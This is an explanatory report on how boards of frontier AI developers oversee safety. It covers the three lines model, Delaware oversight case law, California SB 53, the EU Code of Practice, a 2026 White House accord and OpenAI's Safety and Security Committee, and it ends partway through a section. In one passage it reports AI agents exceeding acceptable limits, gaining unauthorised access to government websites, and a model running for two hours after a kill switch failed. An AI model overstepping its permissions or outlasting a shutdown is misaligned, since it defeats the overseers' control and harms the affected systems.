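# Board oversight and the maturity of safety governance at frontier AI developers

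## Who is responsible for safety inside a frontier AI company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For each new model, the company must decide whether to deploy it, delay it, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. Few laws settle this in advance, so the decision depends largely on people inside the company and on the safety governance that binds them, meaning the roles, rules and checks by which the company makes safety decisions and answers for them.

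Developers describe some safety responsibilities in frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each requires. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023. METR, an independent research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies expressed some intention to set up oversight. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

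### Boards, managers and auditors

Management consists of the chief executive and everyone below who runs the company day to day. The board of directors sits above management, and it hires and can dismiss the chief executive. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body, the board delegates responsibility and resources to management, decides how much risk the company should accept, and oversees the result. Directors also have a legal duty, called the oversight duty, to set up a system that reports serious risks to them and to pay attention to its reports.

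Some directors are executives of the company. Independent directors don't work there and have no business or family ties to it that could sway their judgement. Independence concerns loyalty, so a director can be independent without being able to interpret the results of a safety test. Boards usually assign particular subjects, such as audit or risk, to a board committee, a small group of directors who either decide on the board's behalf or only advise it.

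Directors of an ordinary company serve mainly its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, which is also a for-profit company, must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. In a controlled company, a single person, group or parent company holds more than half the votes for directors, and US stock exchanges exempt such companies from the usual rule that most directors be independent. If the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, even independent directors keep their seats only as long as the chief executive they supervise agrees.

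Internal audit is a team inside the company, independent of management, that tells the board whether controls work. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, stresses that the term means a specific department that reports directly to the board, so an engineer who checks a colleague's work is not doing internal audit.

An external assessor is an outside auditor or evaluator who examines a developer's models, controls or compliance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples, all of which examine models: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme or deceive; and Irregular, which tests models' skill at cyberattack. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that external assessors also examine a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety policy. The AI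 Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the European Union's guide to its AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, defines an assessor as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A small firm that relies on one developer's fees would struggle to meet this definition.

### The three lines model

The usual template for dividing this work is the three lines model, which separates those who run an activity, those who set and monitor its limits, and an independent internal audit. The model seems to have taken shape in financial regulation around 2000 and spread after the 2007–08 financial crisis, when banking supervisors began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version in 2013 and reworked it in 2020. Its *Statements of Position* now include a further revision, dated July 8, 2026 and addressed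 mainly to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged.

Suppose a developer has a new model with strong biology capabilities. The research lead whose team trains the model is in the first line. The team's tasks include training the model to refuse requests for help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and the research lead owns the risk that the refusals fail. A risk team under a chief risk officer forms the second line. It might check whether the testers tried hard enough to get around the refusals before declaring them sound, and object if they did not. Internal audit, the third line, need not review this particular launch. An auditor checks whether the last few releases have the approvals that company policy requires, looks for unrecorded overrides, and reports to the board.

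In its 2020 text, the IIA allows one team to fill both of the first two roles and concedes that a risk team is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting line. The AI Office's code is stricter. To be presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, a large developer must give the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can decline to follow the code and show compliance with the AI Act in another way, but the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026.

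Sources also disagree about which line should run the tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett assigns identifying and estimating risks to the first line, the people who build the model. The code assigns risk assessments to the executive who monitors them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, similarly recommends separate management for development and testing. Two companies could therefore both claim to have three lines but assign their most important test to different ones.

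It is uncertain how much the model helps. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed it. However, he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he admits that his case for it rests on plausibility. When he wrote in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the AI research labs appeared to have adopted it. The big companies' internal audit departments often neglected AI's risks to society, and the labs usually had no such department.

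### From a worrying test to a release decision

Suppose the biology model is three weeks from launch. The testing team gives it to volunteers with basic scientific training and finds that they can plan the production of a known pathogen far better with the model than with a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would call this crossing an "enabling capability threshold", meaning that the model could make extreme harm possible if the company released it without further safeguards. Crossing the threshold starts a review but does not forbid release.

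Three weeks is already a problem, because the company could have built stronger safeguards before it promised customers a date if the team had run the same test halfway through training. METR found that nine of the twelve policies it compared had provisions on when or how often to test, and only seven had provisions on drawing out a model's full capabilities. At some developers, then, a team could follow the policy exactly and still learn what a model can do late or incompletely.

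The results go next to the chief risk officer's team, which asks whether the test was sound and what safeguards the results call for. If the chief risk officer reports to the head of research, every objection goes to the person whose project it would delay. A separate reporting line solves that problem but not others. Schuett summarises critics of the three lines model in banking, who found that risk teams were too close to the people seeking profit, came to share their appetite for risk, and often lacked the skill to challenge them. Risk teams could also fail to notice that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. In the biology case, a reviewer who receives the volunteers' average score without the transcripts may never learn that a few simple rewordings produced the most dangerous answers.

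The company has added a filter that blocks most of the dangerous answers, and the chief executive must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A committee of senior staff advises on the decision; OpenAI has an internal group of this kind, the Safety Advisory Group. The Frontier Model Forum treats the acceptable level of remaining risk as a separate threshold and describes two ways of setting it. A developer can compare the remaining risk with a fixed historical standard, or it can estimate how much risk its model adds given that rivals' models already exist. A fixed standard may hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. With the second method, the acceptable level of risk can rise without anyone breaking a rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A chief executive under pressure to launch has an obvious reason to prefer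 this method.

If the chief executive overrules the chief risk officer's objection to a release, the company's own rules determine whether anyone can reverse that decision. Some boards or committees have an explicit power to halt a release. Others have only the general powers of directors, such as those Schuett lists, which include replacing the chief executive, blocking a strategic partnership, and changing how the company governs risk. Dismissing the chief executive is a drastic way to settle a dispute over one launch, so a board without a narrower power will probably let the launch go ahead.

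In the hypothetical company, the board's risk committee can order a halt. Its members work part-time, depend on the executives for most of what they know, and may never have read a capability test. When the chief executive tells them that the filter is good enough, they need someone who can name a test that would show if it isn't. Under the AI Office's code, boards should ensure that everyone assigned responsibility for severe risks has suitable staff, money, computing power and access to knowledge. Those resources could include a technical adviser for the committee itself.

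The committee probably works from a document that management wrote. This is typically a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner and countermeasures; a heat map, which colours risks by likelihood and severity; or a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. A finding that volunteers got past the filter by rewording the question may appear on the heat map only as an amber square.

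Internal audit is supposed to give directors a second channel of information. The IIA recommends that the head of internal audit report primarily to the board and meet directors without executives present. The difficulty is keeping pace with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three models would launch between annual audits of release approvals.

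A developer that has signed the EU code must also give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time the model goes on the market. The report can come up to 15 business days later if the developer has supplied an interim version and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The office could receive a fuller account of the launch than the directors who could have stopped it.

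### Power, information and willingness

Whether a board can stop a model depends on three separate things: legal power, information and willingness. Legal power is the right to intervene under the company's charter, its bylaws or a contract. Information means knowing, in time and in enough detail, that there is something to stop. Willingness means being ready to accept the consequences of stopping it. In the hypothetical company, different people have the power, the information and the willingness.

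| Who | Power over the release | Information | What may weaken willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | None; it can raise the alarm | First-hand | Managers who want the launch decide on pay and promotion |
| Chief risk officer | Can object | Whatever the testers pass on | Closeness to colleagues in research and product |
| Chief executive | Decides | Advice from both sides, already condensed | Revenue, rivals and promises to customers |
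| Board's risk committee | Can halt the launch | Management's summary | Deference to executives who know more |
| Internal audit | None; it reports to the board | Wide access to records, mostly after the event | Habitual cooperation with management |
| External assessor | None; it can give an unfavourable opinion | As much access as the developer grants | Hope of the next contract |

The testers know the most but have the least power to act. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends protecting whistleblowers, which helps testers report what they know without going through management but gives them no say over the launch. The committee has more power but less information, and a stronger veto would not help directors who hear about the volunteers a month after release.

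Outsiders can check a board's legal power most easily, because much of it is set out in published documents, but its willingness to use that power is harder to establish. The AI Office suggests some signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. These are worth having, but a company can do well on all of them and still have directors who would never defy a chief executive in the week of a launch.

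A veto that no board has ever used does not settle who is responsible for safety. Management may never propose a model that the board would veto, in which case the veto works without being used. Or the directors may not dare to use it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless the minutes show smaller interventions, such as the committee delaying a launch or demanding a second test and reading the results.

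## What do law and public commitments require of the board?

US corporate law gives directors wide freedom to decide whether to sell a risky product, but much less freedom to remain ignorant of the risk. Most of the important cases come from Delaware. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties even though the companies do most of their business elsewhere.

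### The duty to find out

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to look for wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. *Caremark* (1996) changed that. It concerned a health-care company whose staff had allegedly broken a federal ban on paying for patient referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, for instance if they never tried to set up a reporting system. He was approving a settlement, so he held no director liable.

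The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank whose employees had broken the federal Bank Secrecy Act. Under the resulting test, quoted in *In re Citigroup* (2009), a plaintiff must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to put any reporting system in place or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must also show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

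*Stone* classed such a failure as disloyalty. Delaware companies may shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but not for disloyalty. Liability is therefore very hard to establish, and serious for a director who is found liable. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, and this would apply to a chief risk officer.

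The most useful precedent for a company whose main product could kill people is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. According to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), reports of listeria had reached management but never the board. The legal research service Midpage notes that the complaint alleged the board had no committee for food safety, no arrangement for regular reports on it, and no discussion of the repeated positive tests in the minutes.

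Blue Bell's executives reported to the board on operations, but they chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary, the court held that such discretion is not enough for a risk that is "essential and mission critical". Beyond that, the court required only that the board make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", to put a reasonable monitoring system in place, as quoted in Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019). The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not that the directors had breached their duty.

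A frontier developer's board could probably protect itself from a *Marchand* claim with little effort. A safety committee that meets every quarter, hears a scheduled report on dangerous capabilities and keeps minutes is a monitoring system, even if the tests behind the report are poor. A plaintiff would then have to show that the directors saw a warning and knowingly did nothing, as shareholders alleged Boeing's board did after the first 737 MAX crash.

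There are now many warning signs for boards to notice. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. In a separate incident on September 20, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If a board heard about an incident like this and its minutes showed no follow-up, a plaintiff would have a reasonable start on a case.

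Most oversight suits end before anyone hears evidence. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must first ask the directors to have the company sue them, or show that asking would be futile. To show futility, the shareholder must set out specific facts before a court would order the company to hand over its documents. In *Citigroup*, the judge faulted the plaintiffs for accusing the directors as a group, and suggested that allegations against each one might have changed the result.

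Shareholders can inspect some company records before they sue, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal materials such as minutes and board papers. A warning that circulated only in engineers' chat messages would be hard to obtain. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that even after *Marchand* the oversight claim remains "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". If a plaintiff wins, the damages go to the company, so people the product harmed have to bring their own cases.

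### Is a dangerous model a legal risk or a business risk?

The oversight cases help a plaintiff much less if the directors read every report and release the model anyway because they expect the revenue to outweigh the danger. Citigroup's shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the subprime mortgage market, but the court dismissed nearly all of the case. According to Perkins Coie (2009), the court reasoned that the oversight duty doesn't make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging a business risk.

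According to Potter Anderson's note *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, directors must monitor the company for misconduct and illegality, but unless they act in bad faith they aren't liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) observes that the court acknowledged for the first time a duty to oversee business risk, but made it extraordinarily difficult to enforce in the same opinion. Judges are restrained because they see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and Allen had warned in *Caremark* that second-guessing by poorly equipped judges and juries would hurt investors in the long run.

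This distinction has an odd result for AI. Until recently, a US developer broke no AI-specific law by releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Victims might sue for negligence, but no matter how many people could die, the directors had arguably taken only a business risk under the oversight duty.

New AI safety laws may change this by making some of the conduct illegal. California's SB 53, the first such state law, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a frontier safety policy, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the policy.

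A board that knows its company is skipping tests promised in the policy is therefore letting it break the law, which the oversight duty clearly covers. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for these companies, but a Delaware director who knowingly lets the company break the law for profit breaches the duty of loyalty however small the fine.

The argument doesn't extend to the harm itself, though, because SB 53 sets no level of danger above which a developer must hold a model back. A company can publish a lax policy, follow it exactly and lawfully release a dangerous model. It can also loosen a strict policy, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The statute makes decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does, a legal risk, but how much danger to accept remains a business judgement.

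In *Marchand*, Blue Bell pointed out that it had met food regulators' requirements, and the court answered that this did not show that the board monitored safety. The ruling could be read as making safety a board matter wherever a single hazard could destroy the company, even if no statute covers that hazard. A developer's lawyers would reply that food safety is heavily regulated, so the case was about legal compliance. The ruling leaves room for both readings.

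General law may also matter more than AI statutes. Fladgate reports that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. US computer crime law generally requires intent, which would be hard to attribute to a company whose test environment leaked by accident. Intent would be easier to argue if the board knew of several such leaks and let the same tests continue unchanged.

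### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against other interests. Delaware law also requires each company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit named in its charter.

The duty to balance frees directors more than it constrains them. They can delay a profitable model for safety reasons without having to argue, as directors of an ordinary company would, that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders. The statute also protects a decision to release the model, provided that the directors were informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

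Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who hold enough shares, alone or together, can sue. The threshold in a private company is 2 per cent of the shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, it is 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

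*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. Two per cent of that would be $26 billion, whereas a small fund or a few worried employees could hold $2 million in shares. Shareholders who sued would still face a deferential court and would probably get no damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest does not breach the duty of loyalty by failing to balance competing interests properly, so the usual shield against paying damages applies. A court order to stop or reconsider something is more plausible.

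### Developers incorporated elsewhere

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation. A 2025 Texas statute lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3 per cent of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 per cent would be $30 billion. Directors whom the statute covers are liable only if their breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A director who deliberately ignores safety reports might be guilty of intentional misconduct, but Texas has no line of cases like *Caremark* and *Marchand* to support that argument.

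Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, and their directors' duties differ accordingly. AI safety laws, however, don't depend on where a developer is incorporated. For example, any developer that sells in Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act.

### What AI safety laws ask of directors

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed instructions for boards. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. A large developer can satisfy the commitment by giving oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, ownership to senior executives, monitoring to an executive such as a chief risk officer, and assurance to a head of internal audit. This is close to the three lines model, with a board committee overseeing the three lines. However, Commitment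 8 doesn't give the committee the power to stop a release.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed just the safety chapter, which includes Commitment 8.

SB 53 is less prescriptive. A developer must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety policy, but it need not have a board committee. The law's whistleblower rules affect directors most directly. A large developer must give staff who assess and manage severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person. In the biology case, the testers who know about the rewordings would have a legal way to inform the board without going through the managers who want the launch.

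Other states have also taken up frontier AI, including New York in its RAISE Act and Illinois in SB 315. New York broadly follows California in requiring developers to publish a safety policy and keep to it, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Rule | What reaches the board | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Oversight of severe risks, through a committee or another independent body | Enforcement of the AI Act from August 2, 2026 | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
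| California SB 53 | Quarterly account of staff's safety reports | In force January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No fixed task; the developer describes its own governance | In force January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Reports from control teams and auditors, through an independent committee | Signed September 29, 2026 | None |

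Two California bills from 2025 concerned the people who check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified companies some protection against injury claims. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill proposed a new task for directors, but SB 813 would have given boards a financial reason to ask whether their companies could get certified.

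California may soon go much further. According to Hashim and colleagues, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. If they become law, a board would break the law simply by keeping a dangerous model running against a shutdown order. That would move some AI harm from business risk to legal risk in a way that SB 53 does not.

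### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump now prefers this term to "artificial intelligence"). The accord has four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The lowest layer consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. These controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.

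The accord puts an independent board committee at the top of its oversight structure. The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems. Directors used to a management summary would be better informed, but the committee's power is much less clear. The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't prescribe how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds something serious. "Ensure" could mean holding back a release or just asking the chief executive for an update at the next meeting.

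The National Law Review views the accord partly favourably because banks, manufacturers and health-care companies already combine management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight. A duty to have effective controls may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which could be obsolete within a year. The accord itself suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

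The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more enthusiastic. It likes that developers can choose their own auditors without government licensing, and argues that audit records could help courts tell recklessness from an accident. The White House has a similar outlook. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that Trump said they should police themselves.

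The accord, however, contains no penalties, no technical standards and no requirement to publish an audit. It doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, which matters because the developer pays the auditor. It names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump's description of it as "morally binding" is fair, since it has no legal force. Cato also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and what would happen to a new developer that never signed. It worries too that the government could punish a company arbitrarily, because nobody has defined the limits of the government's role.

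The accord's most damaging gap is probably that it doesn't require audit results to be published. Self-policing can work without state penalties if customers, investors or competitors can see who has failed. Under the accord, a company could receive a very poor audit, do nothing about it and truthfully tell the public that an independent auditor had examined its controls.

The accord can gain legal force indirectly. If a developer includes the board committee in the safety policy that SB 53 requires it to publish, California can penalise the developer for not following through. The committee's work also bears on the directors' oversight duty. Once independent directors have received an auditor's report of a serious failure, they can hardly claim they didn't know about it. A company that keeps its promises under the accord may therefore expose its directors to more legal risk than one that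 ignores them, at least if the directors fail to act on what they learn.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could punish signatories for breaking public promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier FTC privacy order. The settlement also changed the structure of Facebook's board by requiring an independent privacy committee.

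This route is slow, however. In the precedent, the earlier order dated from 2012. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order forbidding the practice and can seek penalties if the company then violates the order.

The agency would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affected their choices. Some of the accord's promises are concrete enough for the agency to do this. It could easily make a case against a developer that advertised an external auditor it had never hired. A claim to have robust controls is much harder to disprove, especially if nobody outside the company has read the audit. It also isn't obvious that many people choose a chatbot because of its developer's board committees.

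The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. The president who signed the accord has told companies to police themselves, and he appoints the FTC's leaders, so the agency is unlikely to begin by prosecuting companies for policing themselves badly. State attorneys general have similar powers over deceptive practices and may be more willing to use them. For now, the FTC is more likely to deter outright lying than to enforce the accord.

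### What signatories have done since

In mid-October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force had formally adopted its charter. On December 3, members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing controls over their models' behaviour. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

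The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the minimum standards they might use to judge a company. Those standards are internal, so the six companies could each adopt a different minimum. The promise about boards is the weakest, since each company says only that it "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. A committee that meets on that date will have little to review beyond plans and appointments. Its first serious test will come when an auditor reports a failure close to a launch.

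### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a body that could provide common standards. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, with backing from the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan who hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

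The companies had wanted the government involved. 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

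The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It would also accredit auditors, which would fill one of the accord's largest gaps. The organisers haven't settled whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests some models.

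Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new body is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US brokers. The resemblance is limited so far. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. If a developer can leave the new authority without losing the right to sell its models, its directors can treat an adverse finding as no more than bad publicity.

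Membership is another weak point. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Some critics fear that the authority would become a barrier to competitors that had no part in writing its rules. The authority might also begin with an adviser who helps govern an organisation it is supposed to assess, because the candidates for scientific adviser include Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not formally approached everyone on their list.

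Competition law could also limit how far developers can coordinate on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow such coordination. Fladgate reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and that he warned this could look like "moat digging". Common rules for reporting incidents or accrediting auditors seem fairly safe under antitrust law. An agreement among competitors to delay their models is much closer to what that law exists to prevent, so a board that wants to hold back a model may still have to do it alone.

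## Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

OpenAI's board once had unusual freedom to hold back a model. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company that capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's directors controlled both. According to TIME, they had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement that chief executive Sam Altman had helped design.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

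The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held equity in a company then worth over $80 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to keep the chief executive out, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. Their power depended on both groups, which stood to lose a great deal of money if the directors used it.

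The cause of Altman's dismissal remains in dispute. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave their accounts in video depositions that a jury watched in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Courthouse News, McCauley said that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. Toner said that the nonprofit's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, and that safety lost priority once OpenAI had a for-profit side.

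KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported a verdict for Altman. The verdict doesn't settle why the board acted, because Musk's complaint was that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The review's finding counts against the idea that the board was reacting to a particular dangerous model. But a board that depends on its chief executive for information can't oversee safety properly once it stops believing him, even if it has no concerns about current models.

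### From advice to a veto

A month after Altman's return, OpenAI published guidelines that let the board overrule management on a release, according to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?* (2023). This gave directors an explicit way to stop a single model without removing the CEO.

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, just after the departures of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a leader of its safety research. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". The new committee was weak because Altman, as one of its four original members, was helping to oversee himself, and because its task was to make recommendations to the full board within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024).

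That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. Peters reported in The Verge that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that it could, along with the full board, delay a release until its concerns were addressed. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI had recruited him to the board for his research on AI safety and on how well models withstand manipulation, so the committee had at least one member who could interpret and question a capability test.

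In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit side into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares and held about 26 per cent of the equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object, and it made a list of commitments in return.

The most important power over releases is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

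Other terms of the memorandum support this power:

- The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the two.
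- The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the information its directors regularly receive.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

If OpenAI breaks these terms, California can take the dispute to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum gives members of the public no such right.

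The text explicitly mentions halting releases but is less clear about halting training, and a model can cause harm before release. The committee also oversees "model development", so its approval right may well cover a dangerous training run, but that depends on the contract, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has also never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

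### The steps before a release

If the hypothetical biology model belonged to OpenAI, the decision would now pass through the following bodies.

| Step | Body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and recommends safeguards |
| 2 | Chief executive, or someone designated to act for him | Decides whether the model is safe enough to release |
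| 3 | Safety and Security Committee | Reviews the decision; can demand safeguards, a delay or a halt |
| 4 | Foundation board | The committee's parent body; appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| 5 | Company board | Supervises the chief executive; must consider only the mission on safety |

The last two bodies are a backstop and do not have to vote on each model. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends against releasing the biology model and Altman disagrees, the committee is the first body that can overrule him.

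It matters whether the committee must approve each launch or can only object to it. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on new models. A committee that hasn't finished reading the results would hold up a launch that needs its consent, but not one that goes ahead unless it objects. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that consent is necessary, but again the contract would be needed to confirm this.

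OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't settle who can stop a model either. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the policy in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since before the restructuring, so it didn't mention the committee's place in the foundation or the committee's power to halt a model that meets the thresholds.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

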